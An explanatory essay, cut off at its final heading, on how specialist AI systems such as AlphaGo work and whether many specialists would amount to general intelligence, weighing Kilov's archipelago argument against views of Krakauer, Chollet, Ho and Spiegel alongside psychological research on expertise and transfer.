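# Specialist AI systems, domain intuition and general intelligence

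## Specialist systems, and what intuition and transfer mean

A *specialist system* is an AI system trained and evaluated for one field or family of tasks. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Other specialist systems forecast the weather or play the board game Go. The best of them judge cases in their field very quickly, often at least as well as human experts, and many people now rely on them. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's database of structures.

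Researchers disagree about what specialist systems have learned and what a large number of them would add up to. Some think that enough specialists, properly coordinated, would amount to general intelligence. Others think generality depends on principles that hold across fields, which a collection of specialists would lack. A third group denies that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Much of the argument depends on words that people use loosely, especially "intuition" and "transfer". Go is a good example to use in defining them because its rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and DeepMind published a detailed account of how its program works.

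### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game runs to about 150 moves. Looking only three moves ahead means considering 250 × 250 × 250 lines of play, or about 15.6 million. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts the full tree of possible games at roughly 10^360 nodes, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But if a program could pick out five moves worth considering at each turn, it would have only 125 lines to consider when looking three moves ahead.

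AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, does this narrowing with a neural network. Its *policy network* takes in the board like a small image and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues reported that the network's first choice matched the expert's move in 57 per cent of positions held back from training, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which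 ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

A second network, the *value network*, takes in a position and estimates how likely the player is to win from there. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the strong policy network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

Search then tests what the two networks put forward. AlphaGo runs through possible continuations again and again, and at each step of each run it takes the move *a* in position *s* with the highest total of

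Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result so far of runs that went through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of visits the move has already had. The search tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks with every visit, so a move that keeps producing poor results is chosen less often. When a run reaches a new position, the program scores it in two ways: with the value network, and by playing the game out quickly with a cruder policy. It averages the two scores and uses the result to update Q for every move along the path. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The policy network therefore tilts the search heavily towards a few moves, rather than cutting 250 moves to five.

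The most famous move of the Lee Sedol match, move 37 of the second game, shows how the imitation network and the tree search divided the work. The network put the chance of a strong human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, as Dean recounts, but the program played it because evaluation further down the tree outweighed that first impression. Programs have pulled further ahead of people since. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, Shin had a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

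### Why people call this intuition

The psychologist and AI pioneer Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), explains intuition as recognition. A situation supplies a cue, the cue gives access to something in memory, and that supplies the answer. This is how an expert cook can take a dish out of the oven at the right time without being able to say how long it should stay in. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features we recognise it by. Simon and William Chase had earlier estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

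On this account, *domain intuition*, meaning fast, learned judgement about cases in one field without explicit step-by-step derivation, describes the policy network well. The network learned from a great many past cases, and it produces a judgement in about three milliseconds without giving reasons. AlphaGo's pairing of this network with search roughly resembles how fire commanders made decisions in studies by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. The commanders usually recognised a single plausible action first, then tested it mentally and changed or dropped it if it failed.

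Klein had spent his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman had studied its errors. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can meet both conditions, and some nurses detect a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it. Someone picking individual shares cannot, because any reliable public cue would already be reflected in the price. Feeling sure doesn't make an intuition reliable when either condition is missing, since correct and faulty intuitions feel the same.

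Go meets the first condition about as well as any domain can. The second is harder to meet than it looks, as DeepMind found when it first trained the value network on complete human games. The network memorised how those games had ended, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so millions of positions provided far fewer independent examples than their number suggests. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The first version had learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers on familiar data without reflecting the underlying rule. It recognised games and recalled who had won them, instead of judging the position as DeepMind wanted.

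Beating human experts is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. When cues are weak, a rule that applies them the same way every time does better than a person who applies them inconsistently. A simple weighted sum can therefore outperform a professional while containing little knowledge of the field.

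### Where the likeness to an expert stops

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned from its own games with no human examples, gives the clearest measurements. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated its network at 3,055 Elo without any search and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75 per cent of the time. Recognition alone made the network nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion (3,144). Yet the gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. Simon wrote that a chess master playing quickly, almost wholly on intuition, is only a little weaker than the same master taking time to analyse, but search accounts for far more of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

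The practice behind the judgement also differs. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, or 10,000 games at an hour each, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its longer training run. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, after much that people find harder. A comparison network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played much worse. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero's network probably didn't just learn the human expert's stock of patterns in another form.

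Kahneman and Klein also count noticing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A good physician can sense that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. AlphaGo's networks output move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning, but neither output shows whether the position is an *out-of-distribution case*, one of a kind that was absent from the training data. Strong Go programs have lost to amateurs who steered them into odd positions. "Intuition" is a fair word for how these networks produce a judgement, but it is only an analogy if it suggests that they can tell, as a good physician can, when a case is outside their experience.

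### Terms for what systems learn and carry over

AlphaGo is a specialist in the strictest sense. A *general model* is a single trained model, usually built on language, that handles tasks from many fields. Google's Gemini, for example, works with text, images, audio, video and computer code. A *foundation model* is one that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It can be general or specialist, because the data and tasks can span many fields or a single science. For example, a model that learns from millions of protein sequences, and that biologists then adapt to predict the effects of mutations, is a foundation model specialized in biology.

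A network's *representations*, the patterns of numbers inside it that encode an input, reflect part of what it has learned. Two Go positions that differ by one stone might have almost the same representation if the stone hardly matters, and very different ones if it decides whether a large group lives. Having a *world model* requires more. The network must internally represent the states and rules that produce the data, in a form usable for questions other than the one it trained on. For example, a network trained only to predict the next move in written records of Go games has a world model of Go if its internal numbers also encode where the stones stand and which moves are illegal, so that it could answer questions about those too.

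Limited data usually fit more than one rule, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some kinds of rule over others. AlphaGo's convolutional networks process the board in small overlapping tiles, so they learn rules about local shapes more readily than rules about the whole board. This may be part of why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, though the paper does not offer this explanation.

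*Transfer* is better or faster performance on one task because of training on another. In *near transfer* the tasks are similar, as when a network trained on the full Go board needs fewer games to learn the 9-by-9 board. In *far transfer* the tasks are dissimilar, as they would be if practice at Go improved predictions of protein shape. *Negative transfer* is worse performance on one task because of training on another. For example, some of the cues that nurses used to detect infection in newborns were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who carried over habits from an adult ward would be worse at detecting infection in newborns.

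### Three questions that people run together

Any specialist system raises three questions: whether it handles new cases in its own field, whether its learning helps in another field, and whether the system as a whole counts as general. Writers often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others, a mistake that is easy to make because people use the word "generalise" for all three.

The corrected value network's error on new positions was almost the same as on old ones, so for ordinary Go positions the answer to the first question is yes. Those two error figures don't show whether the network's layers hold anything useful for other tasks, such as chess or medicine. To find out for chess, someone would have to train two chess networks on the same number of games, one starting from the Go network's layers and one from random numbers, and see which learned faster.

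AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but it did not test whether knowledge of one game helps with another. It learned each game from scratch, given only the rules, so it brought no knowledge of Go to chess. Its success at chess is evidence that the training method is general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts AlphaZero with older chess programs, which were so closely tuned to chess that applying them to anything else would take "significant human effort".

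Even within a single human profession, skill at one task may not extend to closely related tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Financial analysts, for example, may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. Psychologists accordingly distinguish expertise from intelligence. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expertise as knowledge that comes from experience and training, and intelligence as pure reasoning ability.

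The third question is also separate, partly because "the whole" need not be a single model. Suppose a menu sends each request to a Go network, a chess network or a shogi network. It plays all three games superbly, but none of the networks has learned anything from the others. Adding a hundred more networks would make the menu broader without adding any transfer. Conversely, a network that learned chess faster because it had trained on Go would show transfer but still be useless to a doctor. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and argues that the largest scientific problems need general systems that can find connections between subjects. The design he has in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions, still includes specialist models. A general model would call on AlphaFold whenever it needed a protein's structure.

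## The view that enough specialists make a general intelligence

Three game-playing networks are plainly not a general intelligence, but three million specialist networks covering medicine, law, logistics and most other things people do are harder to classify. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that such a large and varied collection would be generally intelligent even if its members shared no principles or representations. Kilov calls it an *archipelago of experts*. One module might diagnose retinal disease, another plan supply chains and another read legal documents.

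Kilov argues that human expertise consists mostly of patterns a person has accumulated in one field, and that it works poorly outside that field. We still call it intelligence, since nobody would deny that Garry Kasparov's chess was intelligent. To be consistent, we must then say the same of an artificial system that works in the same way. Kilov concludes that such a system is an AGI if it has enough modules to outdo people across countless fields. Kilov does not formally define AGI, but in this argument it means roughly expert performance over a very wide range of fields.

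Kilov is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). Their paper, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserves the word "intelligence" for solving many problems with a few compressed ideas. Kilov replies that most human thinking would not count as intelligent by that standard either. Whether the reply works depends largely on how people think, which psychologists have studied for decades.

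### Expertise as a store of patterns

The clearest evidence that expertise rests on stored patterns comes from memory for chess positions. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come simply from a better memory. All three players did worse on the random boards than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon inferred that years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units, and random boards contain few such groups.

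Three players make a very small sample, and later work qualified the result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 sets of results on random positions and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The difference was only about one piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. This small advantage fits the pattern account well. A player who knows more patterns will find more of them on a random board by chance, and in a computer simulation, recall of random positions rose as the program learned more patterns from real games. The masters' advantage also seems to have been limited to chess. In a 1927 study that Gobet and Simon cite, top masters beat a control group on tests that involved chess material but not on the others.

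Most researchers would accept this much. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter from the US National Academies, also concludes that experts stand out because of extensive knowledge, not simply because of better memory, higher intelligence or general strategies. Kilov goes further and proposes that each familiar situation triggers its own self-contained routine. On this account, experts look flexible because they have met so many variations that a case which seems new to an onlooker is familiar to them. The chess experiments cannot settle whether this is right, because a player whose patterns were organized around a few strategic principles would also remember real positions better than random ones.

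Kilov attributes experts' specialisation to the demands of difficult tasks. Magnus Carlsen could beat a weak player with any opening, but only a few openings will do against an equal. As the range of acceptable moves narrows, the knowledge behind them has to fit the task more closely, until, like a corkscrew, it is excellent for one job and useless for nearly everything else.

A 1998 match is meant to show the same thing. Kasparov had beaten an opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess, but a month later, when both players could consult a computer, they drew 3–3. Kilov infers that Kasparov's dominance had rested mainly on pattern recognition and rapid calculation. But Kasparov's own explanation was that the computers, which took over the calculating, had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Calculation is closer to AlphaGo's search than to its policy network, so the match, which lasted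 only six games, is poor evidence that his dominance came from a store of patterns.

### How brittle experts are

Kilov also holds that expertise is brittle, meaning that a small change in the task can ruin it. The evidence for this is more mixed. Radiologists search images for small abnormalities for a living, so they are a good test of whether a skill spreads beyond its field. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) tracked the eyes of radiologists and laypeople as they searched complex pictures for hidden targets. The radiologists detected no more targets than the laypeople and took longer on average to find them.

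The surgical evidence is weaker than Kilov suggests. Kilov cites *Attempted establishment of proficiency levels for laparoscopic performance on a national scale* (Van Sickle, Ritter and colleagues, 2007), which found that neither years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations predicted how well surgeons did on a simulator. But everyone in that study had already performed more than 100 such operations, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether experience helps.

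Kilov also cites *Randomized controlled trial of virtual reality simulator training* (Park, MacRae and colleagues, 2007), because scores on a colonoscopy simulator were a poor guide to performance on patients. Only two of the simulator's eight measures correlated with expert ratings. But the trial's main result was that skill transferred. Twelve trainee doctors who practised on the simulator then did better on a live patient than twelve who had no extra training. The groups were small and the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, so the trial is modest evidence of near transfer, though it still counts against Kilov's reading.

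Chess problems give the most detailed results. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. One was a famous five-move sequence that every serious player learns young, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, as did half of the international masters and 18 per cent of the masters. None of the candidate masters, who rank just below masters, found it. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked, every one of these players found the three-move win. The familiar solution had stopped players from finding a shorter one that was within their ability, and it lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker.

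Kilov reads this study and an earlier one like it as showing that experts missed the better solution while less experienced players found it. Bilalić and colleagues found the opposite trend among experts, with stronger players showing a smaller effect. They suggest that the best players remember the less familiar pattern well enough to recall it in the few seconds they spend checking their first idea. That explanation fits Kilov's claim that expertise is made of patterns, but it undercuts the claim that such expertise must be brittle. A large enough store of patterns seems to make a player more flexible within the game.

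Changing the rules of a game tests something slightly different, because nobody has practised the new game. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Deep changes to the game's structure disrupted experts more than novices, which Kilov takes as a drawback of expertise. But Bilalić and colleagues point out that the experts still outperformed the novices. They had lost part of their advantage, but much of what they knew was still useful.

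### Carrying an idea from one field to another

Psychologists have also tested directly whether people can use an idea from one field in another. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined to explode under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

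In one experiment the students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, took a short break and then tried the medical problem. Only 3 of 15 produced the converging rays. Two of the three gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories, so probably just one student noticed the connection. Another 12 students received the same materials plus a note that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the problem. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

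The other experiments produced less extreme figures. When students could look at the story and were told to use it, 76 per cent solved the problem fully or partly, compared with 8 per cent of students who had no story. When the fortress story was the only one they had to memorise, 43 per cent solved the problem before any hint and 76 per cent had solved it by the end. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising far from one medical problem and a handful of stories. Bauernschmidt later replicated at least the benefit of a hint, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

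Kilov reasonably takes these results to show that people rarely reason by analogy unless someone prompts them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a similar pattern across the wider literature. Beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example to solve the next problem, but they do so much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

But the hint did not tell students which story mattered or how it matched the problem, so they had to work out for themselves that soldiers correspond to rays and a fortress to a tumour. Almost all of them could do this after reading one short story, with no practice in either warfare or radiotherapy. They mostly lacked the habit of noticing such correspondences, whereas a collection of specialist modules that share no representations would lack the ability to find them at all.

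Kilov replies that analogy depends on knowledge of the field, both to recognise what kind of problem one faces and to adapt the borrowed solution. In a study by Laura Novick and Keith Holyoak, students learned a method for arranging garden plants in equal rows and then met a problem about a marching band with the same mathematical structure. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded, only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded. Kilov therefore argues that people who apply an idea in a new field usually do so by first learning a good deal about that field.

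Research on training also supports Kilov. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet published meta-analyses of whether chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory exercises improve children's other mental and academic skills. The average effects were small to moderate, but smaller in better-designed studies, such as those where the comparison group also took up a new activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

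Scientists' research skills transfer somewhat more widely. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) asked 4 psychologists who specialised in memory, 6 who worked in other areas of psychology and 30 undergraduates to design experiments to find out why people remember things better when the intervals between study are longer. A computer simulated the results. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists share many general research skills, and that bright undergraduates lack many of them. The study included only ten psychologists, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that expertise is confined to a speciality.

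Expertise does seem to carry over less well to more distant fields. Schunn and Anderson also describe a 1983 study in which James Voss and colleagues asked participants how to raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who specialised in other regions took as much care to define the problem as the Soviet specialists did, although only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument. Chemists did no better than undergraduates. The chemists may have had the right general skills but too little knowledge of Soviet farming to use them, which would fit the dependence on local knowledge that Kilov describes. Together, the studies suggest that human expertise comes in larger and more connected pieces than the islands of an archipelago, though the connections between distant fields are weak.

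### What mental tests have in common

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as vocabulary and spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and called the common factor *g*, for "general". In a typical set of tests, it accounts for around 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people. If human abilities were separate, strength in one should not predict strength in another. The *g* factor therefore looks like a problem for Kilov, who does not discuss it.

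The correlations are among the most reliable findings in psychology, but they don't establish what causes them. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, pointed out that they could arise without any single general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent components of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will have about 25 components in common, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This explanation needs no general ability, but it gives Kilov little support, because the same components still serve many different tests, and an archipelago has no such shared components. A better argument for Kilov is that good health, nutrition and schooling improve many separate abilities at once, so abilities could correlate across people without sharing any components.

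The *g* factor also comes mostly from tests that people have not practised, while Kilov's evidence concerns people with years of practice in one field. General ability could matter a great deal to a beginner and much less to an expert. Keehner, Tendick and colleagues note in *Spatial ability, experience, and skill in laparoscopic surgery* that cognitive abilities can become less important as a skill becomes automatic. If so, Kilov may have described people who are already experts fairly well but left out much of what they used to become experts.

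### From intelligent to generally intelligent

If human expertise is as narrow as Kilov believes, a specialist system can be intelligent in the way that Kasparov's chess was intelligent. But nobody calls Kasparov's chess a *general* intelligence. In Kilov's argument, the generality comes from the number of modules. People are not called generally intelligent for that reason, since no one is an expert in even a hundred fields. The comparison with human experts therefore justifies calling each module intelligent, but it does not show that adding modules together produces generality. Anyone who defines AGI purely by the range of tasks a system can do may accept the conclusion anyway, but then it follows from the definition, and the evidence about human experts is unnecessary.

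Kilov also grants that people sometimes do what an archipelago cannot. Kilov accepts the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electric force and the fading of sound with distance, as a genuine case of one idea applying in several fields, but draws on research on creativity to downplay such cases. On one theory, creative people produce many ideas without knowing which will succeed, and then keep the few that do. A scientist's most influential paper, for instance, is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications. People who seem to have a gift for finding unifying principles may therefore have just been lucky several times.

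Kilov compares them to people who toss a coin 20 times and get 15 or more heads, and estimates that about ten people in ten thousand would do so by chance. The true figure is about 207, which would make luck an even easier explanation. But a principle is no less general if it was found by luck. A student who learns the inverse square law for gravity can apply it to electric charges without repeating the search that led to its discovery. And although the timing of a scientist's best paper is random, some scientists may still succeed more often than others.

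### Learning a new field

The most serious difficulty for Kilov is that human experts can learn. A surgeon may be no better than anyone else at reading contracts, but can go to law school. A fixed set of modules cannot learn a new field this way, however large the set is. In one of Kilov's own examples, expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law that replaced an old one. An accountant who makes that mistake can reread the law and correct it, but a module trained under the old law would keep giving the old answer if it could not be trained further.

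Kilov's paper doesn't explain how an archipelago would acquire new specialists, but one good answer is that the process that creates specialists could be general even if the specialists are not, as with AlphaZero's training method. An archipelago could include a similar process that collects data on an unfamiliar field and trains a new module for it. The system could then enter new fields, as people do, even though its modules would still share no principles or representations. Kilov could add that people also learn slowly, since they need years of practice to become experts.

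This reply weakens the original claim, because the system's generality now lies in its ability to train new specialists, and the number it already has matters much less. Training each specialist from nothing also takes a great deal of experience. AlphaGo Zero could get it by playing against itself, but nobody can generate millions of cases of a rare disease or millions of court cases under a law passed last month. People cope with such fields by using what they already know, including language, arithmetic and everyday knowledge of how things work. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students used a single story to solve a problem from a different field.

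Kilov suggests that AGI of this kind may already be emerging, because large language models function as vast collections of specialised patterns. But a language model is a single network that uses many of the same internal numbers to process law, medicine and chess, whereas Kilov defines the archipelago by its lack of shared representations. Even if these models turn out to be general, that would not show that isolated specialists can be.

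### Problems that fall between modules

Many real problems belong to more than one field. Suppose a patient has a retinal disease, the usual drug is out of stock, and the patient's insurance contract excludes the obvious substitute. Kilov's three modules could each deal with one part, but something would have to recognise that a medical question had become partly a legal one, put the legal question in terms the contract module could use, and weigh its answer against the diagnosis. Kilov says only that "tenuous bridges" connect the islands. Other proposals make coordination central, including *patchwork AGI*, in which general capability first appears in a coordinated group of agents, and Eric Drexler's vision of AI as a set of services.

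Dividing the work is the easier part when a problem makes clear which fields it involves, but the tumour problem does not. In an archipelago with one module for military tactics and another for cancer treatment, the *orchestrator*, the component that splits a task and assigns the parts to specialists, would detect a doctor, a tumour and rays and send the problem to the medical module. The idea that solves it would be in the military module. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students missed the connection in much the same way, but they could find it after a one-sentence hint because the same person knew the story and understood the problem. In the archipelago, a hint would help only if some component understood enough of both fields to compare the two situations and turn a plan for soldiers into a plan for rays.

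## The view that generality requires shared principles

Krakauer and colleagues see the core of intelligence as the ability to recognise that problems from different fields, such as the fortress and the tumour, are the same puzzle. In their view, skill at any number of separate tasks doesn't amount to intelligence.

The argument starts from *emergence*, a term scientists use when a system with many parts comes to follow a simpler description. Water in a pipe consists of vast numbers of molecules, but an engineer can predict its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Replacing fine detail with a few such quantities is called *coarse-graining*.

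AI researchers often use "emergence" more loosely, for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In one case, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues don't think a jump in scores is enough, because training may have programmed the network to do the task. They call an ability an *emergent capability* only if the network has also formed a coarse-grained representation and uses it to do the task. *Emergent intelligence* requires the system to use such representations on a broad range of problems, often by analogy, making small changes to an idea to fit each new problem.

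A pocket calculator contains efficient methods for arithmetic that engineers put there, but it cannot relate one method to another or turn a method into something new. Adding functions would make it more capable without changing this. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at calculation but explains more and more with a modest set of ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", whereas a collection of calculators does "more with more" because every new ability needs a new part.

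They conclude that large language models show emergent capability at best. The calculator comparison can't establish this by itself, because a calculator's methods are fixed and separate, while a network learns its representations and may use the same ones for many tasks. Whether it does depends on its internal workings.

### What the inverse-square law saves a learner

Their main example of a compressed idea is the inverse-square law. Suppose a small loudspeaker sends out sound with power P equally in all directions. At distance r the sound has spread over a sphere with area 4πr², so its intensity is

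I = P / (4πr²).

At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area, so the intensity falls to a quarter. The gravitational force between two masses and the electric force between two charges have the same form:

F = G m₁m₂ / r² and F = k q₁q₂ / r².

Someone who knows the form can take one measurement and predict the strength at other distances. If a sensor reads 8 units at 1 metre, it should read 2 units at 2 metres and 0.5 at 4 metres. A learner without the form might take 300 measurements, 100 for each of the three effects, and would still be guessing about distances beyond those measured.

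Consequences of the inverse-square law also carry over from gravity to electricity. Newton had proved that a hollow spherical shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it. Joseph Priestley knew that a charged metal cup had no noticeable effect on cork balls hung inside it, and in 1767 he inferred that electric force must also weaken with the square of distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published direct measurements of the force in 1785.

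The law needs some adjustment from one field to the next. Electric charges can repel as well as attract, and walls reflect sound. Noise from a long, busy road spreads over a cylinder, so its intensity is inversely proportional to distance, not distance squared. A learner who has only memorised "divide by the square" will get the road wrong, but one who knows that the square comes from the area of a sphere can correct the formula. The same correction gives the electric field around a long charged wire. This kind of correction is what Krakauer and colleagues mean by "thoughtful and minimal modification".

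### Skill and what it costs to acquire

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, whatever form its knowledge takes. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls it "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is what it meets while learning, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test differs from that experience. Leaving out the details, each task contributes

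skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Two hypothetical systems diagnose skin diseases from photographs and are equally accurate on the same new cases. Both began with prior knowledge worth 1,000 photographs, but one then trained on another 1,000 and the other needed 1 million. On Chollet's measure the denominators are 2,000 and 1,001,000, so the first system scores about 500 times higher on this task. The gap would be wider if the million photographs included cases very like those in the test, since the test would then require less generalisation from the second system. If a disease is so rare that doctors have only 2,000 photographs of it, the first system could probably learn to diagnose it, but the second probably could not.

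ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning tests based on Chollet's paper, warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero looks much less impressive as a learner than as a player because it practised far more than any human master could. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

This definition is awkward to apply because someone has to decide how much prior preparation to count. A language model that learns a new puzzle from three examples has already trained on a large part of the internet, and a person who does the same has a brain shaped by evolution and years of schooling. Efficient learning also may not be all there is to intelligence. A retired judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason very well about law. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's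 definition, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers the whole everyday notion of intelligence but accepts that it is a manifestation of it.

### One scientific model in place of many

In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) applies similar ideas to science. She describes the present as an age of "fragmented genius", in which models such as AlphaFold excel in one field but cannot draw on what models in other fields have learned. Nature is not divided into separate fields. Understanding a planetary system, for instance, requires orbital mechanics, atmospheric chemistry and the physics of radiation.

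Ho, who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI to build broader models, wants a single model trained on data from across the natural sciences. Scientific instruments produce many kinds of data, but most of it comes in a few basic forms, such as time series, images or three-dimensional snapshots, and graphs. Ho plans to convert each form into tokens, the small units a model takes as input, and to add tokens describing the instrument and how it collected the data. The model could then represent measurements from a telescope and a wind tunnel in the same internal space. Since energy is conserved in both stars and air, the model might need to learn that principle only once.

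Ho gives Newton's laws as an example of what such a model should find. A falling apple and an orbiting planet produce very different data, yet one small set of equations covers both. Ho admits that building a system that derives such equations from such varied data remains an open problem. Ho sets a lower standard for AGI, the intelligence of a talented undergraduate who does many things well but not perfectly and learns new things quickly.

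Ho's proposal depends on the prediction that learning one science will improve performance in another. A direct test is to train one model on field A and then field B, train another on field B alone with the same amount of computing, and compare them on B. Ho reports that in early tests, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's performance on other fluid problems, such as those in aerodynamics or astrophysics. These subjects all involve fluids and share much of their mathematics, so this is closer to near transfer than far transfer. A gain in genomics from training on fluids would be much stronger evidence for a polymath.

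### Whether joined parts share a concept

Putting many kinds of data into one model may not be enough to give it shared concepts. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, criticises systems that join separate modules for text, images and physical action. In a typical design, *encoders* turn each kind of input into a list of numbers in a common space, and *decoders* turn those numbers into words, pictures or movements. Spiegel argues that much of the meaning lies in how each decoder uses the numbers rather than in the common space itself, so the system's concept of a cup may differ between describing one and picking one up. The objection also applies to Ho's plan if its modules learn separately.

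Spiegel's best-known example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A system trained only on text could instead reject it by treating "fridge" and "apple" as separate grammatical categories and learning a rule that lets only the apple go inside the fridge. Spiegel suspects that language models work roughly like this, using an enormous set of rules about words instead of an understanding of the world.

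With 1,000 objects, that approach needs 999,000 rules about what fits in what, one for each ordered pair. Storing 1,000 sizes and one instruction to compare them would give most of the same answers. This is a clear case of doing more with less, but it also counts against Spiegel's suspicion. No body of text mentions every pair, so a network that had learned rough sizes would handle unfamiliar pairs better, and training could therefore favour it. Experiments have to settle what networks learn, and researchers have tried to do this with networks trained on the orbits of planets.

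Spiegel is more convincing about tasks such as untying a knot or repairing a car, where a written description leaves out much of what matters. Spiegel proposes a system that learns by acting in the world, using one perceptual system for text, images and video and one action system for writing and moving. That might produce more coherent concepts, but the essay includes no experiment in which such a system succeeds and separate modules joined together fail. The evidence therefore does not fully support the title's claim that AGI is not multimodal.

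### One method or many

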